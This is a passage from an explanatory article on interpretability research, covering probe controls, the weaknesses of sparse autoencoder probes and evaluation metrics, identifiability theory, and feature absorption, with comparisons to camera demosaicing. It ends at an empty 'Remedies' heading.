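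*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the idea that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. The probing method it introduces scored 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested it was selective. A random tag depends only on the word, and activations can contain plenty of information about which word the network is processing.

A control can also test whether a probe relies on one suspected correlation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, which keeps the link between position and label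 but removes any other link between activation and label. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, so they were using something besides position.

A test set that breaks the correlation is the most direct check, but someone has to think of the right alternative. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If all the negative examples are other people, a neuron for anything political will score well. If they are random words, a neuron for people will score well. The test set therefore needs both people who are not politicians and political phrases that do not name people.

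Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on individual neurons. When they fixed a French neuron's output at zero in the smallest model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8%, while its error on other text hardly changed. Doing the same in the largest model raised the error on French by only 0.2%, perhaps because other neurons carry similar information. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sparse probe may leave out neurons that matter to the network if they duplicate neurons the probe has already selected.

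An intervention shows that the network uses a neuron, but the choice of inputs still matters. Suppose switching off the neuron for B causes the same harm on every input that contains B. In the original data, the average harm would be nine times as large on inputs with A as on those without, and the neuron would seem to be about A. Only inputs that contain one concept without the other would reveal the mistake. Mueller and colleagues also found that changing an SAE latent that seemed to correspond to one concept often affected several concepts in the model's output.

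The simplest check on the choice of k is to probe all the neurons in the layer. If the full probe does much better, the selected few lack some of the layer's information about the concept. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a full linear probe could predict, with an AUC of 0.925, whether the model's estimate of a particle's direction would be poor, but no single SAE latent passed the tests for this property. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Someone who examined only single latents might have concluded that the information was absent.

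### Probes on sparse autoencoder latents

If an SAE separates the concepts that a layer mixes together, a probe should work better on a few latents than on the original activations, especially when training data are poor. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or text written by ChatGPT. They used the language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

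Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the full activations. Picking the best of many SAE probes after seeing the test results would have unfairly favoured SAEs, so they chose one method per task on separate validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

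With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed from the training inputs, they often did worse than logistic regression.

One of those tasks was detecting the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, and its automatically generated description was "mentions of living rooms". When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. All the training text was in English, so the idea of a living room and the English words for it were perfectly correlated.

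Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In this dataset, the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression probe read the full activation, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text. The correlation between punctuation and authorship was in the labelled examples, so reading every neuron did not remove it.

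In 2024, Bricken and others reported a small advantage for SAE probes, using one dataset and each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this form of pooling on 60 datasets. The share of comparisons that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% once the competing probes could also combine information from the whole text. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from comparing SAE probes with probes that lacked this information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cautions against attributing every disagreement between such studies to pooling, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents.

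Later results mostly agree. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older SAEs on a standard probing benchmark but gains only marginally on the 113 tasks. In *SwordBench* (2026), SAE-based probes on image networks also perform worse than ordinary linear ones. The same gap appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial activations with known features. Linear probes that read the whole activation reached an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the SAEs had lost information that was available in the activations.

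An SAE can also score high without having found the right directions. Chanin (2026) tested SAEs on similar artificial data in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* With nearly all of them, probes using 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, but the average match between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports comparable probing scores for SAEs with random, untrained parts.

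### Unread neurons and untested inputs

These results weaken the comparison between unread neurons and missing colours. In the punctuation example, the error remained even when the probe read every neuron. The comparison was already loose, because researchers choose to leave the other neurons out and a probe does not fill in their values.

But researchers also choose the inputs, and no dataset contains every possible text. If x lists one neuron's outputs on all possible texts, a dataset provides some of these values and omits the rest. This is the camera equation y = Ax, with a mask of zeros and ones for A. Any change to x that affects only the omitted values is in the null space of A. A researcher who calls the neuron "the French neuron" is filling in those values by assuming that it behaves the same way on the omitted texts.

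Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how badly inferring a concept from a neuron can go wrong. They looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, rather than using probes. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

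Across four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also both saw a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the activation space, which nobody would expect to have a meaning of their own.

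Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT's grouping of similar sentences. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to come from the same group and so share a topic, even if the direction does not represent it. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that were not there.

The four datasets also occupied separate regions of the activation space. A missing colour has measured neighbours on the sensor, so demosaicing is interpolation. Using Quora questions to predict how a neuron will respond to Wikipedia is closer to extrapolation, which is riskier. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of the pairs of a neuron and a common token showed the token becoming steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets. Some directions may therefore have a consistent meaning, but a single dataset is a poor guide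 to which ones do.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) does something similar. It uses the Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources, and checks that each neuron's top examples come from at least two of those sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

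Even a varied collection of text may be too small. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to many unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens from the Pile. In a run on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest responses were to the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

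## Sparse autoencoders tested on known features and against random ones

An SAE reads every neuron in a layer, so it avoids one weakness of sparse probing. But it can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still learn the wrong features.

### One activation, two explanations

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, which we can call right, up and diagonal. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. When the activation is (1, 1), two simple explanations fit it exactly:

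| Active features | Strengths | Reconstruction | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and up | 1 and 1 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Diagonal | √2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 |

Both rows have zero reconstruction error, so the SAE uses the diagonal, which has the lower penalty. If the network had actually activated right and up, the SAE would miss both features and report one that was absent.

The same thing happens when the strengths are unequal. Each unit of diagonal replaces 0.71 units of right and 0.71 units of up, which lowers the penalty by 0.41, so the lowest-penalty explanation uses as much diagonal as possible. For the activation (3, 1), that explanation is diagonal at 1.41 and right at 2, with a penalty of 3.41. Right at 3 and up at 1 fits equally well but has a penalty of 4. An SAE that always found the lowest-penalty explanation would never show right and up together, however often the network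 activated both.

The two explanations differ by a vector in the null space of A, as do the black-and-white stripes and the red-and-yellow ones. The sparsity penalty is a reasonable way to choose between them. If the network used the diagonal feature far more often than it combined right and up, the SAE would usually be correct.

A mathematical condition rules out this ambiguity when the directions are known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states it using the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them cancels out. If the spark is greater than 2m, an activation has at most one exact explanation with m or fewer active features. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a set of at most 2m dependent directions. In the example, any two directions are independent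 but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. Explanations with one active feature are therefore unique, because 3 is greater than 2, but explanations with two are not guaranteed to be.

### When dictionary learning finds the true directions

In the example, the SAE at least had the right three directions. Camera software starts with the filter layout, but an SAE has to learn its directions from the activations, so it can also fail by learning the wrong ones. Suppose the network has only two features, right and up, and always activates them equally. An SAE could reconstruct every activation with a single diagonal latent, and we couldn't tell from any amount of data that this latent stands for two features.

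Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until they need to describe a tree on its own. They prove that the true directions are the only efficient solution under three conditions:

1. Every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features.
2. The directions are distinct enough that no combination of 2K of them comes close to cancelling out.
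3. Every set of K features occurs together in some inputs, with varied strengths.

Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents per input. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many active ones for some inputs. The third condition is very demanding because there are more than 10⁵¹ possible sets of 20 active features out of 3,200, too many for any dataset to contain.

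An SAE for a large model probably has fewer latents than the model has features. Peng and colleagues show that a nearly optimal dictionary with too few latents still finds the most frequent features, as long as each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others and a suitable number of latents is active. If the dictionary has m latents, the theorem covers any feature whose frequency is more than a certain multiple of the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common.

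Other proofs need similar assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE variant recovers the features if they are strong enough when present, rarely occur together and have well-separated directions. A survey by Shi and colleagues cites a result that the best possible SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that much of the older theory also assumes that a particular process generates the data.

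Nobody can check these assumptions directly in a language model without already knowing its features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) therefore pursue a weaker goal, which is for separate training runs to agree. Their conditions are low reconstruction error, densely sampled data, enough variety in which latents occur together, and distinct directions for those that do. They can measure how distinct the learned directions are. However, agreement between runs doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, so learning the same directions every time may not be enough.

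### Explained variance and feature recovery

These theorems describe the best or nearly best dictionaries, which training may not find. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tests what SAEs learn from artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 features, drawn from 3,200 with random directions.

The experiment gave the SAEs advantages that they could not have with a language model. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, one for every feature, and a target of 20 active latents. The features were also independent of one another. Random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, so an exact explanation with up to 50 active features is unique. In principle, the activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features.

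The test compares two scores. Explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (average of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

where y is an activation, ŷ its reconstruction and ȳ the average activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average. Feature recovery uses the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest latent's direction, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

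In one version of the test, all the features were equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 inputs to 1 in 300,000, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in practice.

| Design | How it limits or organises latents | Recovery, equal frequencies | Recovery, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 20 largest values for each input | 99.9% | 43% |
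| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a batch, 20 per input on average | 3 of 3,200 features | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation | Almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still reached an explained variance of about 0.67. With uneven frequencies, all four reached about 0.71, so explained variance did not show that TopK had recovered about five times as many features as the others.

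A rough calculation shows how wrong directions can reconstruct activations so well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34. Using that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of the squared error. If each of 20 steps removed 12% of the remaining error, the reconstruction would explain 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%, of the variance. This is optimistic, because later steps have fewer good matches left to use, but it suggests that a dictionary with no true features could plausibly reach an explained variance of 0.67.

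The low recovery with uneven frequencies partly depends on how one counts. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features, as one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theorem. In this dataset, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that misses the rest loses little explained variance, just as a small patch of false colour has little effect on PSNR, but the omission matters if the researcher is looking for something rare.

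*SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, makes the artificial data more realistic. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when a general one, such as "dog", is active. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have too few to represent every feature.

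None of the five designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered all the features it had room for. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but matched the directions poorly, so a better solver for the reconstruction problem made the interpretation worse. Much like the calculation above, these SAEs encode an activation by picking the best-matching latent, subtracting its contribution and repeating the search on the remainder. With fewer dimensions, and so more overlap between features, their explained variance rose while their recovery fell.

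They argue that this is a minimum test, since real networks are unlikely to be easier than data built from exactly the kind of features SAEs assume. That seems right when an SAE fails the test, but the ranking of designs is less certain. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same data, TopK had the best average match, at 0.64 or 0.83 depending on the number of active latents, and Matryoshka had the worst, at 0.31 or 0.38. The two groups used different training settings and matched latents to features differently, which may explain why Matryoshka came first in one study and last in the other.

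### Frozen random parts in real models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used an indirect test. They prevented parts of an SAE from learning and checked whether the usual quality scores fell. Their main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs with 73,728 latents and 500 million tokens of web text. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

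- Frozen Decoder: the latents' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder: the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
- Frozen Encoder: random weights decide which activations each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that reads a single latent. For the editing score, the researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a subject while leaving others alone. For example, they try to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at the intended change and success at preserving the other facts. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

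| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, one language model wrote a short description of each latent from the texts that activated it most. Another used the description to predict which of 100 texts would activate the latent. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. With the Frozen Encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

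The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline scored best on each measure. The reconstruction, interpretability and editing scores are from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but the probing score of 0.69 is from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline is this close to the trained SAE on all four measures.

The baselines are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In both decoder baselines, the encoder can still learn which activations each latent responds to, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on those responses. The Frozen Decoder's random directions also match the overall spread of the real activations, and explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 when the directions were spread evenly instead.

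Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that, 5% of the way through training, one SAE had reached most of its final explained variance while most of its directions were still close to their random starting values. They calculate that there is practically no chance of any random starting direction being within this limit of a given true feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of only about 0.31, lowered explained variance to 0.69 but left probing at 0.64 and editing at 0.68. This supports their view that probing and editing scores are poor evidence that the directions are correct.

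Full training still made a difference. Each score had 30 comparisons between trained and frozen SAEs, covering two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three training runs per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing.

The editing scores in the other two layers are hard to interpret because they all fall between 0.48 and 0.54, for both trained and frozen SAEs. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to make the intended change but preserve everything else. The similar scores may only mean that none of the SAEs could edit the model well in these layers.

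The researchers describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same baselines and report the differences in score. A high score without that comparison is a little like passing the uniform grey test in demosaicing, because a method with the wrong directions can score well too.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

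Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained complete SAEs, but on randomised Pythia language models of several sizes. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of the trained weights. Another version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model. They also tested the models with their weights from before training.

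As a control, they ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared. They used a language model to describe 100 latents from each SAE and test whether the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and randomised models.

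The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random models was wider for small models. Heap and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues could use these scores to tell a trained one-layer model from a random one.

One explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, since any passage contains only a few of all possible words and topics. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have the form Dz, where z is a mostly-zero list of strengths. A random matrix W turns them into

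W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z stay the same. An SAE could therefore find latents for particular words in the output of a layer that has learned nothing. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random networks with a ReLU also preserved sparse structure. These networks also made random inputs easier to encode sparsely. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

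The demosaicing program adds orange to a scene that contains none, but these latents from a random network may describe a regularity that really is in the activations. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned that regularity. The control supports this reading, because the SAE did not produce interpretable latents from every input. But the control is easy to pass, because descriptions based on words could hardly predict responses to vectors that have no fixed connection to words.

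The latents did differ between trained and randomised models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represented more abstract ideas, whereas latents in randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers accept that SAEs may find more in trained models, but argue that average interpretability scores can fail to show it. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. This may be because board positions lack the sparse structure that makes words so easy to recover.

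### How reliable the scores are

Similar scores for trained and random SAEs could mean that both are equally good, or that the scores are too crude to tell them apart. Chanin examined six scores from SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. He repeated the tests with different random choices, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with how well the SAEs recovered the true features in artificial data.

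When he tested the same SAE repeatedly, the standard probing score for a single latent varied enough that two single runs would need to score about 0.035 apart to indicate a real difference. The fully trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder in the table above score 0.03 apart. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise, and still found no significant difference between them.

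Two of the scores failed more seriously. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as doctors who are all men. The test measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents most associated with the irrelevant property. Targeted Probe Perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one category damages that category's classifier more than the others. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training progressed, as if the SAEs were getting worse.

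He also built an artificial SAE with 4,096 true directions and exactly correct strengths. At the standard setting, it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on Spurious Correlation Removal. With 500 latents switched off, SAEs whose learned directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score lower (correlation −0.64).

Sparse probing was the most reliable of the six when run on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks instead of the original five datasets. But when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka designs, only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than those between training runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most precise scores are therefore the weakest evidence of feature recovery.

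An interpretability score averaged over a random sample of latents can also make an SAE look clearer than it is in use, because it weights all latents equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, weighted latents by their share of the total activity on each input. In SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active ones typically supplied 7.8% of that activity. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another.

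### Constraints that suit the data

TopK recovered the features almost perfectly when they were equally frequent, so SAE training can solve the problem under some conditions. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative explanations than a limit on the average. The artificial data also suited a fixed limit, because nearly every activation contained a similar number of features.

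Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, work out what different SAE designs assume about how concepts are arranged. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK SAEs assume that concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions. The assumption about dimensions fails if a model represents some concepts with a single direction and others, such as the days of the week, with a circle in two dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that allows for both kinds of concept and found concepts that the other designs had missed.

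On real activations from Gemma, TopK's advantage disappeared, and its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that its success on artificial data was due to the simplified test. That success is therefore not evidence that TopK found the right features in Gemma. The Gemma scores don't show that it found the wrong ones, since they don't measure recovery.

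Peng and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence from two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. Independently chosen random directions would almost never match, so the SAEs had learned something from the data. But all the SAEs relied on the same sparsity assumption, so they could also share any errors it causes.

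## Feature absorption: gaps created by the sparsity assumption

Feature absorption is the best-documented error that the sparsity assumption causes in SAEs. A latent seems to stand for a general concept but does not activate on some inputs that contain it, because a narrower latent does that part of the reconstruction instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found the problem in latents for the first letters of words and named it in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

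### The latent that missed "short"

First letters make a good test because anyone can check the answer. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan" beginning with T, then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's full activation at that word, and looked for SAE latents that detected the same letter. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

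For most letters, one or two latents clearly aligned with the probe, but no SAE's latents identified letters as well as the probes did. In the sparser SAEs, these latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words.

In one SAE, latent 6510 had an F1 score of 0.81 for "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

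Chanin and colleagues then switched off the latents one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The activation therefore does represent the fact that "short" starts with S, and the model uses it, so the gap is only in the SAE's description.

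To measure how common such gaps are, they used four steps:

1. Find the latents for a letter by sparse probing, adding another latent as long as it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is right.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off each active latent. Count a case of absorption if one latent's effect is much larger than any other's and its direction has a component along the probe's.
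4. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates, and the rates varied greatly between letters. These rates are probably underestimates, because the measure ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed part or the main latent is only weakened. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text and changes at the original word have little effect.

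### Why the gap lowers the cost

Suppose a network represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and activates both on the word "labrador". An SAE can reconstruct this activation exactly in two ways:

| Latents | Active on "labrador" | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador" | Both, at strength 1 | 2 |
| "Dog" and a merged "labrador and dog" | Only the merged latent, at strength √2 | 1.41 |

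On other dogs, the "dog" latent is active at strength 1 in both cases. If 20% of dog tokens are labradors, the average penalty per dog token is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.08 with the merged one. The SAE with the lower penalty still has zero reconstruction error, but its "dog" latent is inactive on labradors.

The arithmetic is the same as for the diagonal feature in the two-neuron example, but here the network has no merged feature. The SAE can still learn a merged latent without adding error to its reconstruction because every labrador is a dog. If "labrador" sometimes occurred without "dog", the merged latent would add a false "dog" component to those inputs.

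A simple encoder can produce the gap. The "dog" latent only has to compute the strength of "dog" minus the strength of "labrador", which is 1 for other dogs and 0 for labradors. Training can also get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE that has moved a fraction δ of the "dog" direction into the "labrador" latent, and prove that the reconstruction stays exact while the penalty falls steadily as δ rises. They let the merged direction grow longer than 1. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, do the calculation with directions of length 1, which gives a penalty on each labrador token of

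(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The sparsity penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1, so each small step towards absorption reduces it.

TopK SAEs have no such penalty, but merging "dog" into "labrador" frees one of their limited number of active latents to reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect on artificial data with four perpendicular features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them all. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, so it was present in a fifth of feature 0's inputs, the same share as the labradors. The latent for feature 0 stopped activating on exactly those inputs, and the latent for feature 1 now represented the sum of both features.

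In less regular data, the general latent can weaken instead of switching off. When feature 0 varied in strength, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 if feature 1 was also present, and dropped to zero if feature 0 was at three quarters of its usual strength. When feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases, feature 0's latent activated at only 0.67 when both were present. A researcher who reads a latent's activation as the strength of the concept would therefore be misled even when the latent stays active.

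### Absorption and splitting

In feature splitting, a related effect, one latent in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for capital L and lowercase l in one Gemma Scope SAE. Each has a clear meaning, and a probe that uses both identifies words beginning with L much better than a probe that uses only one. The researchers do not think such a split is necessarily a problem, because the latents are easy to find and two latents may suit some purposes better than one.

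Absorption is harder to deal with because the general latent still looks complete. Someone who finds a "capital L" latent knows to look for a lowercase one, but someone who finds a "starts with S" latent can't tell from its label that "short" is an exception.

### Which latents an optimal dictionary can contain

William Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives both effects from a single condition. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for "dog" and "labrador", and the second is active only when the first is. Tilting the "labrador" direction slightly towards "dog" lets the "dog" latent be a little weaker on every labrador token without any loss of accuracy, which lowers the sparsity penalty. If the "labrador" latent were sometimes active alone, the tilt would add an unwanted "dog" component to the reconstruction of those inputs, and the "dog" latent could not cancel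 it because its activation cannot be negative.

For a broad latent P and a narrow latent C, the condition for an optimal dictionary is

(largest value of C while P is off) / (average value of C over all inputs) ≥ 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between their directions. If C is never active without P, the left-hand side is 0, and the condition can hold only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore never contains a latent that is active only while a different one is.

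Nested concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" break this rule, so an SAE has to describe them differently. In absorption, it uses one latent for "labrador" and another for "dog, except labradors", which are never active together, whereas in splitting it uses a separate latent for each breed. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others". So the absence of nested latents in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks nested concepts.

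The same reasoning suggests why larger SAEs don't solve the problem. A single latent that points straight at an activation always has a lower penalty than two latents that combine to represent it. With an unlimited number of latents, the best dictionary would have one for every distinct direction in the data, and its latents would not correspond to general concepts.

Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. He used text like the training data and found no violations among the 3,700 frequently active latents, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. He also found none when he included rarer latents, which raised the total to 77 million pairs.

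This test is easy to pass, however. Most latents are off most of the time, so their average values are tiny, and a single token on which C is active without P can be enough. To show that violations can happen at all, he applied the same SAE to other layers, for which it was not designed:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
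| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

The violations are concentrated in a few latents. Of the 22 pairs at layer 6, 18 share one broad latent, which was active on all of the first 40 tokens of a text.

English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. On French text, a latent that responds to foreign words in English text was active so widely that a latent for words like "as" was never active without it. On code, a latent for stray spaces was active whenever a latent for islands and beaches was. On ordinary English text, the members of these pairs were almost never active together. The nesting appeared only because the SAE was applied to unfamiliar data, so Dorrell suggests the condition as a check, which takes little compute, on whether an SAE suits a new dataset.

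As with the recovery theorems, training may not reach the optimum that the condition describes. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial 64-dimensional activations with 256 features. The share of features in nested pairs ranged from none to all across settings. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common method, gave the same result.

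This is weak evidence against absorption. The SAEs also failed when no features were nested, so they hadn't learned the features that nesting would have merged. They were also hardly sparse, averaging at least 75 active latents for each 64-dimensional activation, compared with four to eight true features.

### Nested concepts and coloured texture

The sparsity assumption resembles the colour-difference assumption in demosaicing, which works over most of a picture but fails in fine coloured texture. Sparsity works for concepts that occur independently but fails for nested ones. In both cases, we can tell in advance which inputs are at risk of being reconstructed wrongly.

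Absorption is harder to notice than false colour, which anyone can see by looking at the picture. The texts that most activate the "dog" latent would all be about dogs, and nothing in them would prompt a researcher to check whether the latent also activates on texts about labradors.

Most things belong to some broader category, so nested concepts are also probably much more common in language than pixel-fine coloured texture is in photographs. The colour of a fringe depends on where an edge falls on the sensor, but absorption is built into the SAE's directions, so the "dog" latent will miss labradors every time.

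### Remedies

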